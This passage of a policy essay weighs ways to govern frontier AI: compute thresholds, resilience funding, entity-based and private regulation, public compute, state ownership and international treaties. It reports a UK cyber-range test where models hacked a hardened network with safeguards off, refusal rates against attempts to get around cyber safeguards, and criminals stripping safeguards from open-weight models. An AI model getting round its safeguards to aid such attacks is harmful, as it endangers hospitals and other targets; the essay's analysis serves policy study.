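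He argues that whoever ran a worldwide system of control over computing would also hold enormous power. He writes that he spent months searching for a technical way around this problem and concluded that there was probably none. With democracies weakening, he argues, a ruler could use that power to stay in office permanently, which might be worse than having no future. He still accepts some export controls and some customer checks, but he objects more strongly as controls become more severe.

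Advocates of compute governance propose to measure the quantity of computing. This takes much less information than recognizing every dangerous use, which they don't claim they can do. Under one design in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and gives a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would be about 9.3 million hours on H100s at 30 percent efficiency, so a university that used 50,000 hours would never appear in a report. Another design seals a small "guarantee processor" into the chip's enclosure, where it can check compliance without sending the user's work to anyone. Some advocates want its security components to use open designs, so that outsiders can look for back doors.

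These designs address the privacy objection fairly well as long as dangerous AI requires enormous amounts of computing. As algorithms improve and that requirement falls, a government has to lower its threshold and count more people's chip-hours, or start looking at what they compute. Schneider-Joseph's claim that there is no good technical solution would then be much closer to the truth.

Cryptography also does little to address his worry about power. A chip can keep its user's data secret and still stop working when an official declines to renew its license. The court review and multi-party locks that Sastry and colleagues propose address this more directly. Rasser proposes a permanent agency for reviewing the security of AI models, with legal authority for emergencies and protections against capture by industry. The Supreme Court's 1965 rules for film censorship offer another model. A censor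 had a short, fixed time to either grant the license or go to court, and in court had to prove that the film was unprotected.

Legal safeguards help only if officials can't easily bypass them. The 2018 act already provided for consultation between agencies and public notice before officials control an emerging technology, but the June order took effect through a private letter without either. An automatic expiration date would be harder to avoid. If the letter had expired after seven days unless a judge renewed it, the government could still have acted within two hours of Anthropic's refusal, but by June 19 it would have had to show a court why Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models it had left alone.

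## Proposals to regulate conduct and build resilience instead of restricting inputs

A court could limit how long an order like the one against Anthropic lasts. Some critics want governments to rely less on such orders, and they propose two alternatives. One is to prepare hospitals, utilities and other likely targets for attacks, whichever model an attacker uses. The other is to regulate how AI companies behave instead of what goes into each model. To judge these proposals, it helps to ask whether they still require measuring compute, who gains power from them, and what happens if AI suddenly becomes much more capable.

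### The trouble with a single chokepoint

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies because both changed society enormously but over decades, and they expect AI to do the same. They think the idea of superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent.

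In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI, such as chip export controls, licenses to build or release models, and bans on open weights. They doubt that governments can enforce such policies for long, because many organizations publish their code and training methods and a state can easily afford to train even a leading model. As training gets cheaper, they argue, a government has to watch more people each year to get the same protection.

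American export controls followed this pattern for a while. As *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* recounts, the Biden administration began with a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few products. Within about two years, efforts to enforce those limits had led to the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule. But the next administration dropped the rule, so the escalation wasn't inevitable.

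Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a society relying on one barrier will be unprepared if it fails, which might happen if a thief copies a model's weights or a rival finds a cheaper way to train one. Restrictions can also leave thousands of applications running on the same few models, so that one flaw exposes them all. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

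In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the public can get abilities close to the best models' within a few months, through open weights or paid access. Nonproliferation can therefore delay access by a few months at most. Even so, they call chip export controls "a modest intervention", since countries often restrict sensitive exports to protect a lead. They object that the controls do little to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. This objection does not address the argument that fewer chips mean fewer copies of a model running in China.

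### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan direct most of their criticism at "extraordinary" interventions, which they identify by three features. Such interventions restrict people because of harm that officials anticipate but no one has demonstrated, burden people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypass ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. A measure may have only one or two of these features, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

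The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was a precaution against anticipated misuse, and it cut off ordinary users and skipped interagency review. California's SB 53 is also precautionary, but a legislature passed it in public, and companies can still release the models they choose.

Chip controls fall somewhere in between. They apply before any harm has occurred, and they can delay a Brazilian hospital that has done nothing wrong. The November 2026 rule, issued after the essay, also had no advance public comment period, so it looks less modest than the controls Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind.

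They also ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit where AI researchers may travel. If supporters can't answer, the essay argues, their demands will probably grow as models improve. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed regulated conduct rather than information, covering only people who knowingly aided a crime.

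Supporters could fairly ask in return how much harm Kapoor and Narayanan would need to see before restricting a model. Their essay doesn't set a level, but they accept some delay in release. They think a voluntary program for testing models beforehand could be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to prepare.

### What resilience consists of

Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whichever model caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and expect the first three to be useful however AI develops. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and capacity, for instance by funding research on risks and hiring technical experts into government. The third provides direct defenses, including early-warning systems and help for defenders who want to adopt AI.

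The fourth group of proposals would spread AI widely through competition and open models. Their proponents admit that this would make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while staying ready to change course. This concession matters because the case for openness depends partly on a forecast that may be wrong.

Cybersecurity offers the best precedent for building resilience. In the internet's early years, teenagers could take down leading online shops, and worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, strengthening browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies also used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no person could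 match. Although anyone can download one, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test.

Kapoor and Narayanan want to extend this approach to organizations that are poorly defended today. In controlled exercises, experts would use AI to attack schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, then report what they found. Rewards for finding flaws would cover far more than technology companies' products.

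Defenses against biological weapons apply to the steps after someone has asked a model for help, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic biological products, and governments can track dangerous materials. Trusted experts can also try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find where the safeguards fail. These measures would work equally well against someone who had learned from a textbook. But an attacker can evade screening by finding a single supplier that doesn't check.

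Building resilience instead of restricting inputs shifts costs from AI companies to others. Governments would have to fund much of the work, and hospitals and utilities would have to replace old systems. Kapoor and Narayanan mention industry efforts such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, but consider them insufficient. In *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience.

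The American government also lacks the capacity to organize the work. Congress would have to fund it, several agencies would have to cooperate, and someone would have to warn thousands of local organizations quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the government is bad at this, and that emergency powers tempt officials partly because the president can use them alone. This is a problem for their own proposal. Critics rightly judge export controls by how well governments actually enforce them, and resilience should likewise be judged by how well governments would carry it out.

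### Thompson's objection

The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls the 2025 essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI. He agrees that it fits much of the economic evidence. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American unemployment was still below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

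Thompson then describes what would follow if the essay were wrong and recursive self-improvement gave one country a lasting lead. Cars changed the world too, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, puts the chance that this self-improvement will begin by 2028 at 60 percent.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their 2026 essay in reply. By their account, Thompson thinks that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers didn't expect, and that this may justify stopping companies from selling some products. They complain that he never says what the restrictions would be.

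Thompson's argument is stronger on attacks than on jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic change because organizations need years to rearrange their work around a new technology. They accept that an attacker can skip this process. But a hospital has to go through it to defend itself, so their own account of slow adoption suggests that attackers will often be using the technology before defenders are.

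Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's NCSC, made a similar point in September. Chismon argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. For example, an attacker can accept software that crashes a machine, but a hospital can't let its own software crash an intensive care unit's machines. This counts against the 2025 essay's claim that automated tools for finding flaws tend to favor defenders.

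### The December 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks to test how well AI models can hack. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

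The Zero Energy network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its protections, including a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically blocks attacks on individual machines. Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no login details. It had to obtain a scrambled version of the research system's main administrator password, which would give it control of that system. AISI had deliberately built a weak route into its earlier networks but not into Zero Energy.

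| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can, without human help, break into many well-protected real systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them.

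The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. An important Windows protection was also off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security fixes. A configuration mistake made it possible for the models to appear to be inside the network from the start. Most real companies also rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy didn't have.

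The outside security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in a series of separate exercises. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored 52 percent at evading detection, compared with 51 percent for the older model, and it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. A security team that watches its network might therefore stop attacks that succeeded against Zero Energy, where there were no defenders.

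Even with these limits, the test strengthens the case for defense. Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking skills by around June 2027. Chip limits could hardly stop people from using it, because $168 pays for one H100 for 30 hours at the early-2024 rental price that Sastry and colleagues used, a rental no regulator would notice.

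Attackers are already using weaker models. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combine hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploit are new, so ordinary maintenance would block many of these attacks.

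The same result is also a reason to delay the release of such models. Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, but they need time to repair them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. A fix protects a hospital only after someone there installs it. If 10,000 organizations each paid $168 to have a model test a network like Zero Energy, they would pay $1.68 million in total. The repairs would cost far more and take months. If OpenAI had published the model's weights on the first day, attackers could have started using it during those months.

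Safeguards can also delay attackers somewhat. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent still matter because a patient attacker can try repeatedly. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also often remove its safeguards.

Delay and defense therefore depend on each other. A six-month head start helps little if hospitals don't use it, and a two-year repair program won't help much against a model that anyone can download next summer. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. The December result makes that exception more important than they seemed to think, at least for models whose makers can give defenders early access.

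### Regulating companies instead of models

Resilience measures put few limits on AI developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules for developers that don't depend on measuring each model. Its sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the figure is illustrative and that a legislature could choose another or count only spending on compute.

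Some proposals to supervise AI companies compare frontier AI with banking. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. But a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI company can likewise create dangers that a training-compute threshold would miss, because they don't involve training a large new model. For example, the company might connect a hundred small models into a team, or an employee might steal a valuable algorithm.

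Ball and Ramakrishnan outline several possible sets of duties without choosing one. Under the lightest, a covered company would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems. Between reports, it would also have to disclose any decision likely to make a system much more capable. Nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counts as new. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or independent safety auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest option resembles nuclear regulation, with operating licenses and constant inspection.

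A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and this would be easy to spot because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

Smaller companies with capable models are a bigger problem. Suppose a startup spends $200 million, distills a leading model, and produces a system that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. It would have no obligations under the $1 billion rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the gap and write that they have no "very good answer". If only a few such firms existed, a second rule with a lower trigger might cover them. If there were many, governments might consider restricting who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan think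 that situation would amply justify massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

### Certified private regulators

Dean Ball had described another alternative three months before the joint paper, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private organizations to set safety standards. AI developers could choose one to certify them, and it would audit them once a year. In return, a certified developer would not be liable in tort for harm caused by someone else's misuse of its model.

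If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but generally not the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private regulator withdrew the certificate. The protection wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of its model, or claims under other laws, such as civil rights laws.

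Ball points out that victims receive about half of the money paid in American tort cases, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. A federal program for vaccine injuries delivers about 85 percent to victims. He also compares AI with electricity and telephones, whose suppliers usually aren't liable for crimes that customers commit with them. But a power company can't tell whether a customer is using electricity to commit fraud, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse some harmful requests. The threat of lawsuits encourages developers to do that, and under Ball's plan the certificate would have to provide the incentive instead.

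Letting developers choose their own regulator creates a risk of capture, because a lenient regulator could attract the most clients. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's license, and every company it had certified would then lose its protection, even those that had done nothing wrong. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But if three of the five largest developers had chosen the same regulator, the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

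The private regulators would also have to hire some of their experts from the companies. The paper suggests making staff sell their shares in AI developers, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and limiting the share of staff who come from industry. These rules would help with personal conflicts of interest, but the regulators would still need clients to stay in business. Khan raises a similar objection to auditors whom AI companies hire and pay.

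### What three states already require

State laws have adopted parts of these ideas. California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks, protects employees who report dangers, and gives companies 15 days to report a critical incident. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

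Ball and Ramakrishnan see triggers that test both compute and company size, like California's and New York's, as a sensible step toward fully entity-based rules. The Illinois audit resembles the yearly check in Ball's private system, but it is compulsory and doesn't depend on a promise of protection from lawsuits. The state fines are a weak deterrent for the largest companies, since $1 million is about 0.0015 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its August 2026 rate. A company that lost protection from lawsuits after a major cyberattack could owe far more.

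| Approach | Does it need a compute count? | Whom does it strengthen? | What if capability jumps? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resilience | No | Organizations that receive help, and the AI companies that sell them defensive tools | It helps if the defenses are already in place |
| Entity-based regulation | No, unless lawmakers add one | Developers below the spending line | Large developers must report it, but a small one need not |
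| Private certification | No | Certified developers and their private regulators | Standards can change quickly, but developers may stay out |
| California and New York laws | Yes | Developers below the revenue line | The state learns about a critical incident within days |

A reporting deadline of a few days may be too long after a large jump in hacking ability. At its median speed, GPT-6.2 Astra could break into four networks like Zero Energy, one after another, in the 72 hours that New York allows for a report, and an attacker could run many copies at once. The report would still help other organizations prepare, but only if officials passed the warning on quickly.

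Of these approaches, only the strictest form of entity-based regulation, which requires operating licenses, would let officials stop a dangerous release. A government that chose a lighter approach would still have to decide whether to keep an emergency power like the one it used in June. If it did, it could base limits on the three marks of an extraordinary intervention, requiring officials to show evidence of a specific danger, restrict only the dangerous use where possible, and defend the order in public soon after issuing it.

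## Proposals to share compute, ownership and decisions

Tighter rules for emergency orders would restrain officials, but the same few companies would still own the chips and decide who may use them. Some critics want to change that within one country, by building public computing facilities, regulating cloud companies as utilities or taking shares in AI developers. Others want to give foreign governments, including China's, a say in decisions that Washington now makes alone.

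### Public computers

A government can buy computing power and let people use it free. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), where Gupta and Reddie want to run their tests, began as a pilot in January 2024. It matches researchers with machines, data and tools contributed by agencies and companies. Its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which is making the program permanent, counts more than 800 projects so far. According to Bruch (2026), the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run a new operations center for the program, with $35 million over five years for coordination and support. That amount would buy about 230 H100s a year if it all went on chips.

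CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* put the pilot's initial capacity at 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly equal to 5,000 H100s. But most of the machines already had other work. Counting only the time they could give to AI projects, CSET estimated a total of 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations:

3.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3.77 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 850,000 seconds, or about ten days

Together, the researchers therefore had the equivalent of ten days on all the machines, about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes a single model poses systemic risk. This estimate is for the 2024 launch, and capacity may have grown since.

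Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that neither of the two clusters in Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) had added chips since the resource opened in July 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer* had promised a sixfold increase in Cambridge by spring 2026, for £36 million. Narayan's figures for the existing Cambridge machine don't show that increase, though the university may be installing the new chips as a separate system.

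| Resource | AI chips | Users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NAIRR pilot at launch | Equivalent of about 5,000 H100s | American researchers, for part of the year |
| UK AIRR, April 2026 | About 6,500 | British researchers and startups |
| Colossus 2 | About 550,000 | SpaceXAI |

Based on the chip count in *Sovereign by necessity?*, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 85 times as many chips as the two British clusters combined. The British government plans to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, as part of a public compute budget of up to £2 billion. Even if the number of chips grew twentyfold, the AIRR would have less than a quarter as many as Colossus 2 has now. And if the world's AI compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning project, it will increase twentyfold in a little over two years, so Britain's public share would shrink.

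Public computers can do useful work without matching those of the leading companies. If the 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI, the larger British cluster, perform like H100s at 30 percent efficiency, the whole machine would need about ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations. No team will get the whole machine for that long, but researchers can use a small part of it to run copies of an open-weight model and look for ways around its safeguards. This research gives governments a source of expertise outside the companies they regulate.

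Public money can also strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. Davies and Vipra of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, spoke to more than 20 policymakers and experts for *Computing Commons* (2025). They sort public compute into general-purpose supercomputers, machines built for AI, networks of smaller centers, and vouchers for commercial clouds. The three largest cloud companies have 63 percent of the market, so if users spend vouchers the way other customers spend money, those companies get 63 cents of every dollar spent through vouchers. Publicly owned AI machines avoid the cloud companies but usually contain Nvidia chips, and once researchers have written software for those chips, the government has a reason to buy from Nvidia again.

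Davies and Vipra recommend keeping industry lobbyists away from the design of these programs, exploring conditions on who gets access, and combining the programs with measures against market concentration. They also find that most existing programs mainly serve researchers rather than broader public purposes, which may limit how much the spending can shape AI in the public interest.

### Cloud companies as utilities

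Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposes one such measure against concentration. He shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology, so he looks for laws that worked on earlier technologies. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025) argues that policymakers have focused on chips and harmful content and neglected the cloud companies in between. The cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google also design chips, build models and invest in AI companies. Ramzanali says some cloud companies have given firms they invested in priority over other startups for computing power.

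Ramzanali suggests three remedies. Suppose a startup rents chips from a cloud company that also sells its own chatbot. An interoperability rule would make it easier for the startup to move its data and software to another provider. A non-discrimination rule would require the cloud company to offer the startup the same terms as a favored firm. Structural separation, the strongest of the three, would forbid the cloud company from owning a competing model business.

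His precedent is the railroads, which controlled 90 percent of the coal market at the start of the twentieth century. A railroad that sold coal could charge a rival mine more for transport, and the mine had no other way to reach its customers. States and then Congress responded with rules against discriminatory pricing.

The comparison is weaker for cloud computing. By Akimitsu's figures, the cloud market is less concentrated than what US agencies call highly concentrated, and a startup that gets a bad offer from Amazon can try Google. A regulator would also find it harder to compare prices for AI clusters than freight charges for a ton of coal, because clusters may differ in their chips, network, delivery date and contract length. A customer who commits to five years has a legitimate claim to a lower price.

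A duty to serve everyone on equal terms also conflicts with compute governance, which relies on cloud companies to check customers and turn some away. A law could exempt refusals that the government requires, but a cloud company might then use a doubtful security concern to keep out a competitor. Structural separation would remove a conflict of interest by forbidding investments like the billions of dollars that Amazon and Google have each put into Anthropic, but it would also remove one of the main sources of money for challengers. None of the three rules would increase the supply of chips, so during a shortage they would only change which customers have to wait.

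### Half of the AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to own half of each large AI company. His bill, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time tax that companies would pay in shares. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury. An investor who had owned 20 percent of the company would then own 10 percent.

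The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, according to the bill's summary. A growing company would owe the tax within 90 days of reaching that level, which gives a founder with $190 million in sales a strong reason to stop growing. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from the rest.

A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. With half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder decision that needs a majority. It would also appoint representatives to each company's board. These representatives would have to promote public safety, worker welfare and other goals even when this cost the company money, and other shareholders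 could not sue them for doing so. A public representative could therefore argue against a training run before it began, and this would not require a compute threshold.

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But the same money can't also pay for health care and housing, which the bill also lists as uses. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund might have to sell some of the shares that gave it control. The estimate also relies on current valuations, which would probably fall once investors expected directors to put other goals ahead of profit.

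The American Action Forum objects that politicians would use the shares for political ends. Companies might compete for the White House's favor instead of for customers, or use the government's representatives to lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a practical worry. A president who wanted a company to drop its limits on domestic surveillance could nominate commissioners who agreed, though the party limits and the list from Congress would restrict the choice. State shares can come with state influence, as in China. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing holds "golden shares", usually small stakes with special rights, in leading AI companies.

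A single owner across the whole industry could also weaken competition. American law generally bars one person from being a director of two competing companies, because the competitors might coordinate. Sanders's bill would put representatives with the same instructions on every large AI company's board. It would forbid the commission to coordinate how the companies compete, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. Supporters of an AI slowdown might welcome some coordination. Subscribers have sued four companies for publicly backing a slowdown, whereas a common owner with a legal duty to public safety might get the companies to slow down without an agreement among them. It is unclear whether the bill's ban on coordination would let the commission do that.

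Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no cosponsors in June. But President Trump has also proposed a federal stake in AI companies, without saying how large, and the bill's summary quotes OpenAI and Anthropic in favor of public wealth funds. Alaska's oil fund paid every resident $1,000 in 2025. A similar AI fund could share profits without giving officials votes or board seats, which would leave decisions about models with the people who make those decisions now.

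### What a country without a frontier lab can afford

An American wealth fund would pay Americans but not people in countries such as Kenya or Portugal, which could still lose access to American models overnight, as foreign users did in June 2026. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey consider what such countries can do, and rule out training frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, and its owner has to keep replacing it to stay near the frontier. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI.

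Woodward and Rogoyski propose combining several cheaper measures:

| Measure | Approximate cost | What still depends on the United States or China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiated guarantees of access | Mainly diplomatic effort | Whether the producing country keeps its word |
| Domestic inference for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Chips and export licenses |
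| Adapting open-weight models to local needs | Less than $10 million per model | New models to adapt |
| Pooled regional computing | Billions for large sites | Imported chips |
| Training experts and testing models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Whether experts stay |
| Basic cybersecurity | Varies | Very little |

Many countries can afford domestic inference. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At about $40,000 each, 64 of Nvidia's B300 chips would cost $2.6 million, and ten such systems would cost $26 million before servers, buildings and electricity. But sales to most buyers in a country on the November 2026 list, such as Indonesia, would need American licenses, so such a country should install the chips before a dispute begins.

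Woodward and Rogoyski propose that important organizations use two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, keep an open-weight model on their own machines as a fallback, and practice switching to it. If the US government withdrew a model again, a hospital's security team could then keep working, though with a worse tool.

The proposed access guarantees would include published criteria for restrictions, consultation before they are imposed, exemptions for allies, and compensation or other remedies. Woodward and Rogoyski make the best argument against relying on such guarantees, using the example of GPS. For years the United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. European countries had been allied with the United States for decades, but they could afford an alternative to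 relying on its promises and built their own system, Galileo. A country is in a better position if it can threaten to retaliate, as the Netherlands can because it is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment. Smaller countries would have to bargain as a group.

Pooling money helps less than the sums suggest. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI and build four or five sites with about 100,000 processors each. Together, these sites would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, and all their chips would be imported. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion since early 2024, but it still accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 percent had a foreign partner, usually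 an American one. These countries often still depend on the United States, but for chips instead of cloud services.

Protecting essential services, the least ambitious item on the list, is therefore the best value. No foreign government can withdraw a software repair. Woodward and Rogoyski think that money spent on this protection "almost certainly buys more protection today" than money spent on training a model. The attacks that Britain's NCSC has described support their view, because they exploit old weaknesses.

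### Open-weight models as insurance

A country that has stored a model's weights can keep running it whatever the US or Chinese government decides, but it may not get the next version. China could hold back future models under the export controls it proposed in October, and reports in July said the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A startup association wrote to the administration in protest. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others then argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries should keep their own copies of the weights rather than rely on a website or cloud service to keep supplying them.

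Criminals can keep copies too, and can often strip out the safeguards. The British and American government institutes that test AI examined Kimi K3 in July. In a 32-step test on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The best closed models finished six or seven times in ten, with their safeguards turned off for the test. K3 also failed to achieve the most serious kind of break-in with any of 41 software flaws, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The best closed models succeeded with 20 of the flaws on average.

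In July, the open model was less dangerous in attackers' hands than the closed ones, but for the same reason it was a poorer substitute for defenders who had lost access to them. A model that can find vulnerabilities in a hospital's network for the hospital can also find them for an intruder. As open models improve, they will become more useful as a backup for defenders, but their misuse will also do more harm.

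This objection applies more to publishing models than to using them. If Malaysia's government downloads a model that anyone can already get, it gives attackers nothing new, but a government that pays for a new model and releases the weights may give them new abilities. British companies are using Isambard-AI to build a national open-weight model, which is due in late 2026. They should test what the model adds to an attacker's abilities before they publish it, because they can't withdraw it afterwards.

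### Limits that bind both sides

The chip controls reduce China's supply of chips but don't limit training in the United States, whereas a reciprocal agreement would restrict both countries. Graylin and Rosenwasser favor cooperation with China where both countries face the same dangers, and argue that Beijing already regulates AI more firmly than Americans think. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public, and more than 700 large models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. Beijing can therefore make companies wait for approval, but that doesn't show it would limit what a laboratory trains for internal or military use, which an agreement on frontier AI would have to cover.

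Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe how a worldwide pause could work. One of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. Governments would first agree on a limit to the compute used in any training run. An expert panel would revise the limit, using broad tests to see when developers had reached the same ability with less compute. A global registry would track advanced chips from the factory to the data center, and sellers would check their buyers. Some chips would stop working at a built-in limit or without a renewed license. Inspectors would audit the records. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax, where a legislature sets the rates, employers withhold the money and auditors look for evasion.

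Suppose that the limit is 10²⁶ operations and that a country declares a cluster of 100,000 H100s. At 30 percent efficiency:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 3.4 million seconds, or 39 days

Inspectors who visited every three months could miss an entire forbidden training run. They would need continuous records and a way to tell training apart from serving customers, since the same cluster can do both.

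Cloud records and electricity meters could supply some of this now. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the tools a treaty most needs are the least developed. On-chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a training run did still require research, and a lock that opens only when several parties agree is speculative. A treaty might work without tamper-proof chips if governments could not interfere with their chips without leaving evidence, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

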